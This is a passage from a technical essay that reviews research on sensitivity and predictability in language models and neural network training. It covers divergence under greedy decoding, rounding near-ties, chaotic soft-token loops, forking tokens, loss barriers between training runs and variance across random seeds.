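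In another test, Li and colleagues set the smallest 5% of activations in each layer to zero, and accuracy on 11,528 multiple-choice questions fell by over 20%. They interpreted this as sensitivity to initial conditions. But the test damages every layer of the network, so it is weak evidence of what a tiny change at the start would do. They also define an exponent for how fast a change grows across generated tokens, but don't measure it.

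An exponent makes more sense in a network that repeats the same layer. In *Recurrent Self-Attention Dynamics*, Tomihari and Karakida (2025) studied networks that apply one self-attention layer repeatedly, mostly to solve Sudoku puzzles. In the accurate ones, the largest exponent was close to zero, typically about 0.1 per loop. At that rate, a difference grows only about fivefold over the 16 loops used in training. Networks designed to settle steadily toward a fixed state had negative exponents and solved fewer puzzles. These networks lack feed-forward blocks and the mask that stops a language model from using later tokens, so the figures don't apply directly to text generation.

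### Growth across tokens

When Jaca and colleagues followed their runs from token to token, both runs at first produced the same text, because picking the most probable token discards any difference too small to change which token ranks first. The disturbance survived in the activations for the prompt, which attention keeps feeding into later steps. The measured distance between the runs sometimes shrank.

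Eventually the disturbance made one of the runs choose a different token. The two runs then continued different texts, and the distance between them jumped and soon leveled off. About 90% of the pairs followed this pattern of a hidden difference and then a sudden split.

An exponential curve describes such a jump badly. Jaca and colleagues fitted one to the distance between each pair of runs, starting from the first token, and the fits were generally poor. They therefore also used the first-divergence time, the number of tokens before two runs first differ, which varied widely from pair to pair.

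A deeper problem is that the exponent describes how vanishingly small differences grow. Under greedy decoding, a small enough disturbance changes no token in a text of a given length, barring an exact tie, so the two texts would be identical. A strict exponent for the text therefore misses the effect of disturbances of finite size, which are the ones that matter in practice. Jaca and colleagues accept that the discreteness of tokens prevents a robust estimate, but they still place the model near the "edge of chaos", citing its sensitivity and its bounded but non-repeating states. The sensitivity is well supported for this one small model, but the sudden splits between texts are weaker evidence for chaos in Lorenz's sense.

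They also limited attention to the most recent *w* tokens to test what carries the disturbance forward. With a window of one token, nothing could carry it forward and the runs never split. With very small windows, they split almost at once. At intermediate sizes, the runs often stayed identical permanently, because the same new tokens filled the window before the disturbance had changed any choice, and attention could no longer reach the disturbed prompt. With large windows, the runs again split after the usual delay. In ordinary generation, attention can still reach the prompt, so a disturbance in it can take effect hundreds of tokens later.

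### Rounding errors and near-ties

Two runs can diverge even if nobody disturbs them. Computers store numbers with a limited number of digits, so the result of a long sum depends on the order of addition. BF16, a common 16-bit format for language models, can represent 1 and 1.0078 but nothing in between. Adding 0.0016 to 0.0027 and then adding 1 gives 1.0078, but adding 0.0016 to 1 and then adding 0.0027 gives 1, because each result is rounded back to 1.

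The order of addition depends on the hardware and on the batch, the group of requests that a processor handles together. *Stochastic CHAOS* describes how the software can add numbers in a different order when the batch size changes, so another user's request can change the rounding in yours.

Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, ran four models with greedy decoding on 12 combinations of processor type, number of processors and batch size. On AIME 2024, a set of 30 competition math problems, one reasoning model's accuracy in BF16, a 16-bit format, had a standard deviation of about 9 percentage points across the combinations. The length of its answer to a given problem had an average standard deviation of about 9,200 tokens. In FP32, a 32-bit format, both figures fell to zero.

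Such small errors can matter when the top two tokens are nearly tied. In one example from Yuan and colleagues, "know" had a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91%. Under another configuration, the probabilities were 46.64% and 46.65%, so the model output "have". The reasoning models' top two tokens often had very close probabilities.

Even changing the number format on the same processor usually changes the text. Du, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant*, compared BF16 with FP16, another 16-bit format, and found that 49% to 100% of prompts produced different texts, depending on the model and the benchmark. When they recalculated only the last step of the network in FP32, and only where the top tokens were close, the share of identical texts rose by 22 to 36 percentage points on one type of processor. This supports the explanation that texts diverge where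 the top tokens are nearly tied, though many texts still differed, presumably because of rounding earlier in the network.

A simple model shows how the horizon would then depend on precision. Suppose two runs split whenever the gap between the top two tokens is smaller than the rounding error, and this happens at a fraction *q* of tokens. The chance that they still agree after *n* tokens is

(1 − *q*)^*n*

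Half of all pairs split within about 0.69/*q* tokens. If *q* is one in a thousand, that is about 690 tokens. Rounding ten times more finely makes such ties roughly ten times rarer, so the horizon grows about tenfold. Under the horizon formula for chaotic systems, the same improvement adds only a fixed number of steps.

FP32 has 16 more bits of precision than BF16, so it is 65,536 times finer. If errors grew by even 1% per token, the extra precision would lengthen the horizon by only about 1,100 tokens. Yuan and colleagues allowed the reasoning models up to 32,768 tokens, yet FP32 removed all variation in length on the competition problems. This result fits the near-tie model better than exponential growth at such a rate, although it can't rule out slower growth.

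Rounding is also deterministic. *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) describes custom processor code that fixes the order of addition and so reproduces a model's output bit for bit. With this code, running the model predicts its greedy-decoded text exactly, at any length. A forecaster with only a short description of the mechanism still couldn't predict which token the model would choose when the top two are nearly tied.

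### A loop with a measurable exponent

One way to get a true exponent is to remove the step that picks a token. Jones (2026), in *Chaos and bifurcations in continuous language-model feedback*, did this in fifteen models with between 0.5 and 72 billion parameters. Each model received a fixed prompt followed by a single vector *x*. Its output probabilities then determined the next vector, a "soft token" that averages the embeddings of all tokens, weighted by their probabilities:

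F(*x*) = sum over tokens *t* of *p*(*t*)·*e*(*t*)

Here *e*(*t*) is the embedding of token *t*, and *p*(*t*) is its probability after the prompt and *x*. Each step replaces *x* with F(*x*). If "it" has a probability of 60% and "there" has 40%, the next input lies between the two embeddings. The loop's state is continuous, so even the smallest difference the arithmetic can represent can carry over to the next step.

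Jones controlled the loop with two settings, temperature and steering. The temperature *T* divides the model's scores before they become probabilities, so a higher temperature makes the probabilities more even. Steering adds a fixed vector to the activations at a middle layer. Depending on these settings, the loop either settled into repeating text or behaved chaotically.

The derivative of the loop gives some insight into why. In models that use the same embeddings for input and output, it is the product

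DF(*x*) = (1/*T*) · Σ · J

J is the Jacobian of the whole transformer, from the input vector to the final activations. Σ is the covariance matrix of the token embeddings under the current probabilities, which measures how spread out the likely tokens' embeddings are. Suppose only two tokens have nonzero probability, *p* and 1 − *p*, and their embeddings are a distance *d* apart. The variance along the line between them is *p*(1 − *p*)*d*². This is 0.25*d*² at even odds but about 0.01*d*² when one token has 99% probability, so the loop is about 25 times more sensitive at even odds, other things being equal.

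This formula explains why chaos should be most common at intermediate temperatures. At very high temperatures, 1/*T* is so small that every difference shrinks. At very low temperatures, a single token usually takes nearly all the probability, and Σ vanishes faster than 1/*T* grows. The high-temperature result is a theorem, but its bound is loose. For the 0.5-billion-parameter model, it guarantees stability only above a temperature more than a thousand times the highest at which Jones found chaos without steering.

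The formula also helps locate the source of the growth. In the same model, the step from final activations to the next soft token stretched differences about 13 times more in chaotic loops than in nearly unsteered loops at the same temperature, while the transformer's contribution hardly changed. Steering thus seems to create chaos mainly by making more tokens compete. But the transformer is still necessary. Jones proved that this loop could neither cycle nor become chaotic if the transformer passed its input through unchanged.

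### Ninety steps

Jones used rounding errors to test whether the exponents predict how runs separate. He ran 192 chaotic and 192 periodic loops twice each from the same start in 64-bit arithmetic, changing only how the processor grouped the loops into batches. In 190 of the chaotic loops, the two runs drifted more than 1% apart, close to the step that their exponent implied, with a median ratio of 0.91. In 182 of the periodic loops, the runs stayed within 1% for all 1,500 steps. When the batch layout was also fixed, the two runs were identical in every loop.

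The comparison with the exponents was retrospective, since it used the smallest difference that appeared in each run. A separate test with deliberately added differences confirmed the growth rates in chaotic loops. But more than 10% of the periodic loops also separated when the added difference was a billionth or larger, so the test failed one of its preset limits.

One chaotic loop had an exponent of 0.359 per step, measured over 300 steps. Assume that rounding makes two runs differ by one part in 10^16, and call the forecast lost when they differ by 1%. The horizon formula then gives

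ln(0.01/10^(−16)) / 0.359 = 32.2/0.359 ≈ 90 steps

A second implementation of the same loop gave an exponent of 0.332 over 1,000 steps, which would extend the horizon to 97 steps. In BF16, where rounding errors are about 0.4%, the formula gives a horizon of fewer than three steps. Jones found that runs in BF16 separated within one or two steps in almost every loop, including the periodic ones.

A forecast from a short description would start with a much larger error. Even if the description gave the state to one part in a thousand, the error would reach 1% in about six steps. Jones concludes that a complete account of one forward pass would not predict a long chaotic trajectory, because no summary using a few features could give the state to enough digits. That seems right for the exact states of a chaotic loop, but the text is not necessarily as hard to predict.

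In one of the chaotic loops, the most probable token followed the same seven-token cycle for all 2,000 recorded steps, but the probabilities never repeated. At one point in the cycle, the top token's probability varied between 0.235 and 0.254. On one line of settings, 65 of the 182 chaotic loops produced perfectly repeating text like this. The repeating pattern makes the text easy to forecast, even though the state behind it can't be forecast very far ahead.

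This loop differs from ordinary text generation, which adds a definite token at every step and uses the earlier text to choose the next one. The loop keeps its prompt fixed, carries over only one soft token, and never selects a definite token. When Jones let one model use its last 8 or 16 soft tokens instead of one, the loop was chaotic at more than four in five of the temperatures tested, up from one in three. This suggests that carrying over more soft tokens makes the loop less stable, but it doesn't show what happens when the model has to choose definite tokens.

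Some loops built from ordinary text also settle into a pattern. Jaca and colleagues cite work by Wang and others in which models that repeatedly paraphrased their own output fell into periodic cycles, with less and less variety in the wording. Once someone recognizes such a cycle, they can easily forecast how it will continue.

### Forecasting with the network's derivatives

In the same soft-token loop, knowledge of the network's internals did produce successful forecasts. At one temperature, Qwen2.5-0.5B can settle into a loop whose leading tokens are "is it is it". This loop is stable just below a steering strength of 0.06279827. At that value it merges with an unstable loop and both disappear, which mathematicians call a fold. Just past the fold, the state still moves very slowly near where the loop used to be, so the model writes "is it" many more times before it breaks away.

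Jones wanted to predict how long this would take. Differences in most directions die out quickly near the fold, so a single coordinate *v* describes the slow movement. One round of the loop, which covers two steps, changes it by approximately

*v* → *v* + Aε + B*v*²

Here ε is how far the steering strength lies past the fold. The constants A = 4.834 and B = 25.43 come from the network's first and second derivatives, so no one has to fit them to observed passages. Treating the motion as continuous gives the number of rounds needed to pass from −U to U:

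*n* = (2/κ) · arctan(BU/κ), where κ = √(ABε)

For ε = 0.00001 and U = 0.1/B, κ is about 0.035. The formula gives 70.4 rounds, and the network took 71. Ten times as far past the fold, the formula gives 13.2 rounds, and the network took 14.

Jones had developed the explanation at this fold, so he tested it at four others and wrote down the forecasts before running the loops. Across two stages of testing, the continuous formula came within one round of the measured time in 42 of 48 cases. In the first stage, his main forecast came from repeating the one-coordinate rule step by step. It missed one of 24 cases, which failed his criterion that all of them be within one round. The continuous formula was his secondary forecast and got all 24. He made it the main forecast for the second stage, where it got 18 of 24 and failed the same criterion. All six misses were at one fold, where the predicted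 times were 3% to 5% too long.

Even so, this is strong evidence that derivatives can forecast behavior. The forecasts were made in advance, for folds not used to develop the explanation, and were usually almost exact. The system can be chaotic at nearby settings, so the possibility of chaos does not rule out prediction from mechanism. Near a fold, the formula reduces the behavior of hundreds of millions of weights to two numbers. This fits the definition of mechanistic understanding used here, though the formula identifies no features or circuits.

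The formula has a narrow range of use. The tests started the loop at chosen points in the slow region. When Jones let the loop run freely, it left the region and returned at irregular places. Given each measured point of return, the formula had a median error of 4% to 8%, but single errors reached 71%. Running the loop would also have given the exact answer in under a thousand forward passes. But once someone has calculated A and B, the formula gives the passage time for any small distance past the fold.

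### Do different texts give different answers?

A model's answer can sometimes be forecast further ahead than its exact tokens, because two texts can use different words and still reach the same conclusion. Jones tested this on 256 grade-school math problems with Qwen2.5-7B, changing only the batch size, from 16 prompts to 8. With ordinary greedy reasoning, the model solved 89% of the problems, and only 2.3% of its answers changed, or about six. With Soft Thinking, a published method that feeds back soft tokens, 21% changed. But the model solved only 22% to 30% of the problems that way, and many of the changes were from one wrong answer to another.

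Three reasoning models gave less stable answers. The same change of batch size altered 10% to 22% of their answers with ordinary sampling and 15% to 29% with Soft Thinking. Almost all these changes occurred when a model reached one of the length limits Jones had set, which were 1,536 steps for the reasoning and 256 tokens for the answer.

| | Soft Thinking | Ordinary sampling |
|---|---|---|
| Changed answers, all problems | 161 | 132 |
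| Changed answers on problems that hit a limit in at least one run | 158 | 132 |
| Changed answers on problems that finished in both runs | 3 of 480 | 0 of 477 |

Part of the explanation may be that rounding makes one text slightly longer, so that it reaches the limit before giving an answer while the other text finishes. But the problems a model finishes early are probably also easier, and a model that is sure of its answer may reach it by many routes. The figures can't separate these explanations. In a smaller test, which also used a different processor, Jones raised the reasoning limit to 4,096 steps for one of the models, and 17% of its sampled answers still changed. He therefore does not claim to know how often answers change when reasoning runs to completion.

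A model's accuracy seems to vary more on difficult problems. The 9-point spread that Yuan and colleagues found on 30 competition problems is a difference of nearly three problems, though they allowed far more tokens. On MATH500, an easier set of 500 problems, the same model's accuracy varied by only about 1 point.

A chaotic soft-token loop was also a poor predictor of ordinary mistakes. Jones had Qwen2.5-7B answer 4,000 multiplication problems by ordinary sampling. The model was 7.1 percentage points less accurate on problems whose prompts gave a chaotic loop. After he controlled for the difficulty of the problems, it was 0.15 points more accurate on them, a difference indistinguishable from zero. The model's uncertainty about its first token accounted for nearly all of the original gap.

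### Finding where an outcome is decided

A forecaster who cares more about a model's final answer than its wording can estimate how likely each answer is at a given point in the text. Bigelow, Holtzman and colleagues (2024), in *Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation*, estimated these probabilities for GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model. They generated one text by greedy decoding, then replaced each token with each likely alternative in turn and had the model finish the text many times. A second model extracted the final answer from each completion.

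This is an ensemble forecast in which the runs differ in their next token instead of their starting state. To get the forecast at a given token, Bigelow and colleagues weight the answers that follow each alternative by that alternative's probability. In one of their illustrations, someone asks who the British head of state is, and the model begins by stating the current year. Suppose it has a 40% chance of writing "2021", after which it names Queen Elizabeth 95% of the time, and a 60% chance of writing "2024", after which it does so 2% of the time. Before the year appears, the forecast for Queen Elizabeth is

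0.4 × 0.95 + 0.6 × 0.02 = 0.392, or about 39%

The probability of the outcome is 39% before the model picks its next token and either 95% or 2% afterwards. If the model picks tokens at random, even a forecaster who knows the weights perfectly can't improve on the 39% forecast without also knowing the random numbers.

Bigelow and colleagues used a statistical test to find tokens where the forecast changes suddenly, which they call forking tokens. They found many examples across seven tasks. In a question from HotpotQA, a set of questions that require several facts, the correct answer, Robin Tunney, remained the most likely until token 34. The forecast then switched abruptly to a wrong answer, Mia Sara. Some forks occurred at tokens that seem to carry little meaning, such as punctuation marks or the choice between "that" and "who".

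*Forking Fast* (2026) reports that the forecast of a text's answer typically stays flat or drifts slowly over long stretches between forks, then changes sharply, sometimes after a single token. No single number of tokens can describe how far ahead such a text can be forecast, because a forecast of its answer may hold for hundreds of tokens or fail at the next one, depending on how close the next fork is.

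Finding the forks this way takes a lot of computation. For a 300-token answer with three plausible tokens at each position, sampling 30 continuations of each token would require 27,000 runs and about four million tokens. Even then, an estimate near 50% would have a standard error of about 9 percentage points. *Forking Fast* tries to find the forks with fewer samples.

Both methods find forks by running the model. Someone who understood the mechanism could save most of this work by predicting from the activations which tokens will change the outcome. They would need to find near-ties between tokens and also know what the rest of the text depends on, as the head of state's name depends on the year. Many near-ties, perhaps including the one between "know" and "have", change only the wording.

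## Do nearly identical training runs end in the same network?

Training is a loop too. Each step of gradient descent takes the current weights and produces slightly different ones, which go into the next step. Write θ for the full list of weights, ℓ for the loss (the measure of error that training reduces) and η for the learning rate, which sets the size of the steps. One step is then

θ → θ − η∇ℓ(θ)

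where the gradient ∇ℓ(θ) lists how steeply the loss rises with each weight. If two runs start from almost the same weights, they may or may not end in almost the same network. This matters for interpretability, because what researchers learn about one network carries over to a retrained copy only if training produces the same mechanism again.

A toy example with a single weight *w* shows how nearly identical runs can end at different weights. *Leveraging chaotic transients in the training of artificial neural networks* (Jiménez-González, Soriano and Lacasa, 2025) uses the loss *w*⁴/4 − *w*²/2, which has valleys at −1 and 1 and a ridge at 0. With a small learning rate, runs that start at 0.500 and 0.501 both end at 1, but runs that start at 0.001 and −0.001 end in opposite valleys. At a learning rate of 0.1, the gap between the second pair at first grows by 10% per step and stops growing at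 2, when both runs have reached a valley floor. With a learning rate above 1, the steps overshoot so far that runs can't settle on a valley floor, and at some higher rates the weight moves chaotically.

### Loss barriers

Real networks have far too many weights for anyone to see the valleys, so researchers test whether two finished networks lie in the same one by walking in a straight line between them. They mix the two lists of weights in varying proportions and measure the loss of each mixture. The loss barrier is the largest amount by which a mixture is worse than the two networks would suggest:

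barrier = max over α from 0 to 1 of [ℓ(αθ + (1 − α)θ′) − αℓ(θ) − (1 − α)ℓ(θ′)]

In the toy example, the loss is −0.25 in both valleys and 0 on the ridge, so the barrier is 0.25. Two networks with a barrier near zero between them are called linearly mode connected, and researchers usually say they lie in the same basin.

In *Linear Mode Connectivity and the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, Frankle, Dziugaite and colleagues (2019) used this test to find out when training settles on a basin. They trained an image classifier for a while, made two copies, and finished training each copy with a different random order of examples and different random alterations to the images. They then measured the barrier in error rate between the two copies and treated any barrier below 2 percentage points as zero.

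| Network | Images | Share of training after which both copies reach the same basin |
|---|---|---|
| LeNet | MNIST (handwritten digits) | 0% |
| VGG-16 | CIFAR-10 (small photos in ten classes) | 1.5% |
| ResNet-20 | CIFAR-10 | 3% |
| Inception-v3 | ImageNet (larger photos in 1,000 classes) | 16% |
| ResNet-50 | ImageNet | 20% |

Copies made at the very start ended in different basins for every network except LeNet, and mixtures of these copies did no better than random guessing. Copies made later have less time to drift apart, which could have produced the same pattern, so Frankle and colleagues retrained the late copies of two networks for the full number of steps. The results hardly changed.

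### Changing one weight

These copies received different random noise at every remaining step, so the experiment can't show how small a difference can separate them. In *Nondeterminism and Instability in Neural Network Optimization*, Summers and Dinneen (2021) changed a single starting weight by one bit, the smallest change a 32-bit number allows. The finished models varied about as much as models trained with different random choices throughout.

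Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025), in *The Butterfly Effect*, extended this to changes of any size at any point in training. Their spawn-and-perturb experiment has five steps:

1. Choose starting weights, either random or from a pretrained network.
2. Train the network for *t* steps.
3. Copy it, and add a perturbation of a chosen size to the copy's weights.
4. Finish training both versions on the same examples in the same order, with the same random alterations and deterministic arithmetic.
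5. Measure how different the two finished networks are.

Without a perturbation, the two networks end training identical, so any final difference between them must come from the perturbation. Kwok and colleagues perturbed the weights either in random directions or in the direction of one extra training step. They expressed the perturbation's size relative to the network's random starting weights.

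Kwok and colleagues perturbed a ResNet-20 at different points in its training on CIFAR-10. A perturbation of 0.01% at the start reliably produced a large barrier. So did a perturbation of that scale to just one of roughly a million weights, a change well below the rounding noise of ordinary hardware. The same perturbations had much less effect after about 125 of the 25,000 training steps (0.5%). By the halfway point, only perturbations of about 10% still produced a barrier.

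That is earlier than the 3% that Frankle and colleagues found for the same design. The two figures are compatible because a single small perturbation disturbs training less than different noise at every later step.

Two networks can compute the same function and still have a barrier between them, because reordering the neurons within a layer, along with their connections, changes the list of weights but not the function. Kwok and colleagues tried to undo any such reordering with a matching algorithm, and the barriers did not shrink. The algorithm may miss the best match, but a comparison of the networks' internal activations also showed larger differences where the barriers were higher. The runs therefore seem to have learned somewhat different functions.

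Raising the learning rate more gradually at the beginning of training reduced the sensitivity, as did using a wider network with fewer layers. Combining the two reduced it more than either alone, but a barrier remained when the perturbation came at the very start.

### Starting from a pretrained network

Developers often fine-tune a pretrained network, which means training it further on a narrower task. Kwok and colleagues pretrained a ResNet-50 on CIFAR-100, a similar set of photos in 100 classes, then fine-tuned it on CIFAR-10. When fine-tuning began from a late pretraining checkpoint (a saved copy of the weights), the barrier stayed at zero even with a 1% perturbation at the start.

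Language models did not follow this pattern consistently. MultiBERT is a set of retrained versions of BERT, an early language model. Kwok and colleagues fine-tuned its checkpoints from 20,000, 200,000 and 2 million steps of pretraining. On two of five tasks, one asking whether a text answers a question and the other whether one sentence follows from another, the last checkpoint produced the largest barriers. It also produced the most accurate fine-tuned networks on both tasks, so instability is not a sign that training went badly. When they fine-tuned OLMo, a model with a billion weights, on math problems, longer pretraining also made it less stable. They suspect, but have not tested, that long pretraining fits a model so closely to its original data that the model becomes brittle. Each fine-tuning result averages only two runs.

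### Is training chaotic?

A small difference ε between two runs changes at each step according to the curvature of the loss. In a direction where the curvature is *h*, one step turns ε into

(1 − η*h*)ε

The difference shrinks if *h* lies between 0 and 2/η. It grows where the loss curves downward (*h* < 0), as on the toy example's ridge, or curves upward so sharply that the steps overshoot (*h* > 2/η). If the absolute value of the multiplier 1 − η*h* stayed above 1, the distance between runs would grow exponentially, as it does in Lorenz's equations.

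Kwok and colleagues found that neither the distance between the weights nor the barrier grew exponentially over training, and that the curves for perturbations of different sizes were nearly indistinguishable. In the fine-tuned ResNet-50, a perturbation of 0.001% left the two networks 39.4 units apart at the end, and a perturbation a thousand times larger left them 40.4 units apart. With steady exponential growth, the second distance would have been a thousand times the first.

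Kwok and colleagues do not identify the cause. Tiny differences may grow very fast for a few steps and then reach a size that no longer depends on how large they were at first. Whatever the cause, the horizon formula for chaotic systems requires a steady growth rate, which these runs lack. Knowing the starting weights a thousand times more precisely would apparently delay the separation very little.

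Training also becomes less sensitive to small changes as it goes on, whereas errors in a chaotic system keep growing, on average, no matter when they begin. Training is more like Lorenz's fluid under weak heating, which settles into one of two steady circulations depending on its starting state. "Butterfly effect" is a fair name for the sensitivity to a change in one weight, but standard training does not seem to be chaotic in the strict sense.

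Training can become chaotic at unusually high learning rates. Jiménez-González and colleagues trained a network with 64 hidden neurons on MNIST, using all the training images at every step so that no randomness remained. They then repeated the training with each starting weight changed by at most 10^(−8). At a learning rate of 10, the distance between runs grew exponentially for about 30 steps and then leveled off. The average exponent was 0.68 per step, so the distance roughly doubled each step during this growth.

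The network reached 90% accuracy in the fewest steps at a learning rate of about 7.5, which was also where nearly all starting points began to show exponential growth. At a rate of 0.01 the loss fell smoothly, and at 20 the network learned nothing useful. These results come mostly from small networks trained without random batches, so they show that training can be chaotic but don't establish that it usually is.

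The same group compressed these runs in *Scalar Representations of Neural Network Training Dynamics* (Jiménez-González, Soriano and Lacasa, 2026). They replaced the roughly 50,000 weights at each step with a single number, chosen to preserve the distances between different moments of training as well as possible. These numbers still gave an accurate Lyapunov exponent and the typical time after which runs stop resembling each other. However, the method can't replace training, because calculating the numbers requires the weights from every step of a run.

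### An early unstable phase

Several groups divide training into an early unstable phase and a later stable one. In *Deep learning versus kernel learning* (2020), Fort, Dziugaite and colleagues found that the first two or three epochs (passes through the training examples) determine which basin a small image classifier ends up in. They also found that the tangent kernel, a table of how much a training step on one example changes the network's output on another, changed quickly during those epochs and more slowly afterward.

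If the kernel stopped changing, the rest of training would follow linear equations, which are much easier to solve. Fort and colleagues tested this by switching to linear equations partway through training. When they switched after 15% to 45% of the training time, the result was as accurate as full training. Linear equations can therefore approximate the later part of training, at least for the accuracy of these networks, but only after the early part has been run normally.

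*New Evidence of the Two-Phase Learning Dynamics of Neural Networks* (Zhou, Yang and colleagues, 2025) places the change at an "inflection point", where the path through weight space turns. This point came at around step 2,500 in VGG-16 on CIFAR-10, and between steps 100 and 500 in ResNet-20. A tiny perturbation before it led to barriers and different answers later, while one after it had little effect. After that point, the kernel kept changing but stayed within a narrow cone of directions.

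Zhou and colleagues conjecture that a boundary separates chaos from stability during training. They used only one perturbation size, which can make a gradual change look like a threshold. Kwok and colleagues varied the size and found that networks kept becoming more stable throughout training, fastest at the beginning, which suggests a gradual change more than a sharp boundary. Both studies found sensitivity in the early steps, but neither measured the steady exponential growth of small differences that would justify calling that phase chaotic in Lorenz's sense.

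### Where training fails

Sometimes a forecaster only wants to know whether a run will work at all. If the learning rate is too high, the loss can grow without limit. In *The boundary of neural network trainability is fractal*, Sohl-Dickstein (2024) mapped where this happens for a tiny network with 16 hidden neurons and 272 weights. He gave each of the two layers its own learning rate and trained the network once for each pair of rates on a 4,096 by 4,096 grid. He then zoomed in on the boundary between converging and diverging runs, doubling the magnification about 50 times.

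The boundary kept showing new detail over more than ten powers of ten in scale in all six versions of the experiment, including one with random batches and one with a single training example. *Mapping the Edge of Chaos* (2025), which reports similar boundaries in small transformers, gives the fractal dimensions from Sohl-Dickstein's experiments as 1.17 to 1.98. A smooth curve has dimension 1, and a curve that fills an area has dimension 2.

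The dimension D determines how much a forecaster gains from knowing the settings more exactly. Covering the boundary with squares of side δ takes about δ^(−D) squares, each with area δ². The region where an error of δ could change the outcome therefore has an area proportional to

δ^(2 − D)

If the boundary is smooth, specifying the settings 1,000 times more precisely shrinks the uncertain area of the map by a factor of 1,000. At D = 1.55, the value for random batches, the same precision shrinks it by a factor of only 1,000^0.45, or about 22, and at D = 1.98 by only about 13%.

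Such a boundary can arise without a complicated network. *Complex fractal trainability boundary can arise from trivial non-convexity* (2024) started from a simple loss and added increasingly rough ripples. The boundary became fractal once the ripples were rough enough to give the loss some downward curvature.

Far from the boundary, it's easy to forecast whether training will converge, and Sohl-Dickstein notes that some stretches of the boundary aren't fractal. If the first layer hardly trains, for instance, the problem reduces to linear regression, which has an exact solution. But he also says the best settings tend to lie near the edge of instability, so developers have a reason to work near where forecasts are hardest.

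### What stays the same across runs

Networks from different runs can end in different basins and still perform equally well. Jordan (2023), in *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets*, trained a small image classifier 60,000 times on CIFAR-10, changing only the seed, the number that fixes all the random choices. The networks averaged 94.42% accuracy on the 10,000 test images, with a standard deviation of 0.149 percentage points. The best and worst networks differed by 1.4 points, enough to make one seed look clearly better than another.

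Almost all of this difference was luck. Jordan split the test images into two halves and picked the quarter of the networks that did best on one half. On the other half, they beat the average by only 0.02 points. He estimated that accuracy over the whole population of images from which the test set was sampled had a standard deviation of 0.033 points between runs.

The individual answers varied much more. One test image got the right answer from 36.2% of the networks and another from 60.7%. If these results were independent, 21.97% of the networks should have been right about both, and 21.83% were. Most pairs of images behaved this way, so each run resembles tossing a differently weighted coin for each image. The total number of correct answers hardly changes from run to run because the differences on individual images average out.

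The share of networks that give an image a certain label also roughly matches how often that label is correct. For example, among images that 30% to 40% of the networks call a cat, about 30% to 40% really are cats. Forecasters call this calibration, and here the training runs take the place of the runs of a weather model. Jordan credits Jiang and colleagues with discovering this pattern in neural networks.

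Calibration makes it possible to calculate how much test scores will vary. Take a task with two possible answers, and let *q* be the share of runs that answer "yes" to a given image. Among images with that *q*, a share *q* really are "yes", so a randomly chosen run is wrong with probability

*q*(1 − *q*) + (1 − *q*)*q* = 2*q*(1 − *q*)

Across runs, whether the answer to one image is right or wrong has a variance of *q*(1 − *q*), exactly half the error rate. For a test of *n* images with independent errors, the variance of the score is therefore

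error rate / 2*n*

For a 5% error rate and 10,000 images, the formula gives a standard deviation of 0.16 percentage points. Jordan tested it on 511 ways of dividing the CIFAR-10 classes into two groups, and it predicted the variation between runs almost perfectly (R² = 0.996).

Two runs also disagree about an image with probability 2*q*(1 − *q*), the same as the error rate. We can therefore estimate how often two trained networks err on new images of the same kind by counting how often they disagree, without knowing the right answers. This forecast requires no knowledge of either network's mechanism. To be useful, a mechanistic forecast of the error rate would have to be more accurate or work where this one fails.

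The average loss of language models also seems to vary little between runs. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) reports that the loss of a 300-million-parameter model had a standard deviation of about 0.008 over five runs. Changing only the starting weights or only the order of the data produced nearly as much variation as changing both, which fits the finding that any small difference is enough to make two runs diverge.

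### When seeds lead to different outcomes

Jordan found two exceptions. One was fine-tuning BERT-Large, the larger of the two original BERT models, to recognize paraphrases. Measured accuracy varied greatly from run to run, and the variation reflected real differences in quality between the trained networks.

| Training | Standard deviation on the test set | Estimated standard deviation on all similar data |
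|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 4 epochs | 0.56 points | 0.52 points |
| CIFAR-10, 64 epochs | 0.149 points | 0.033 points |
| BERT-Base, fine-tuned | 0.80 points | 0.21 points |
| BERT-Large, fine-tuned | 2.24 points | 2.08 points |

The other exception was test data of a different kind from the training data. Among 1,000 networks trained on ImageNet photos, accuracy had an estimated standard deviation of 0.034 percentage points on similar photos and 0.257 on sketches of the same objects. Training examples apparently don't fully determine how a network will treat unfamiliar ones, and the random seed also affects this, as it does in small networks that learn to classify strings of parentheses.

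*Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) found cases where runs split into separate groups. Zhao, Qin and colleagues trained small transformers from hundreds of seeds to add numbers of up to 35 digits, then tested them on 40-digit numbers. At many model sizes, some runs did well and others failed, with few in between. The two groups remained when a continuous measure of error replaced the all-or-nothing accuracy score. As model size increased, the share of successful runs rose gradually, even though the most common result jumped from failure to success.

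They found a similar split in a real language model, Qwen2.5-0.5B. To avoid training it from scratch many times, they randomized its last attention layer and its output layer in 80 different ways and trained each version further. One-tenth of the new data came from MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. One group scored near 0% because its models did not answer in the required format, while the other scored at least 25%, the level of random guessing. When MMLU made up more than a fifth of the data, all 80 models reached about that level. This method may not reproduce all the variation between complete training runs, but it shows that a split can occur outside toy tasks.

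An average over such runs may describe a network that no run produces, so it can be as misleading as the average of Lorenz's two directions of circulation. A useful forecast gives the probability that a run succeeds and the performance to expect if it does. Estimating that probability before training is part of the wider problem of predicting a model's loss and skills from its size and data.

Researchers studying mechanisms have begun to identify what separates the successful runs from the others. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (Baherwani, Chen et al., 2026) studies Pythia, a family of language models with checkpoints from ten seeds at each size. In one task, the prompt counts from 1 to 9 and then from 1 to 8, and the model should continue with 9. Every model at the two largest sizes tested, 160 and 410 million parameters, learned to do this,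 but some smaller models never did. The models that learned it did so abruptly and at very different points in training, though larger models learned it earlier on average.

When the jump happened, some attention heads began to attend to the previous token and others to the token that the model should copy. Baherwani and colleagues took the attention patterns of 16 heads from the first checkpoint with the skill and inserted them into the checkpoint just before it. The earlier model could then do most of the task, which is good causal evidence that the attention patterns were the missing part. But the patterns came from a checkpoint that already had the skill, so the experiment explains the jump in hindsight but doesn't show how to predict whether or when a given run will make it.

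## What can be forecast about a network before it is trained?

Developers can't repeat a large training run until it goes well, so they try to forecast the result before they start. They are best at forecasting the average loss, which hardly varies between runs even when the resulting networks differ. These forecasts require no knowledge of what happens inside the network. Other forecasts, of the path training takes or the traits a model picks up, rely more on the mechanism. Researchers have tested these less, with mixed results.

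### Extrapolating the loss

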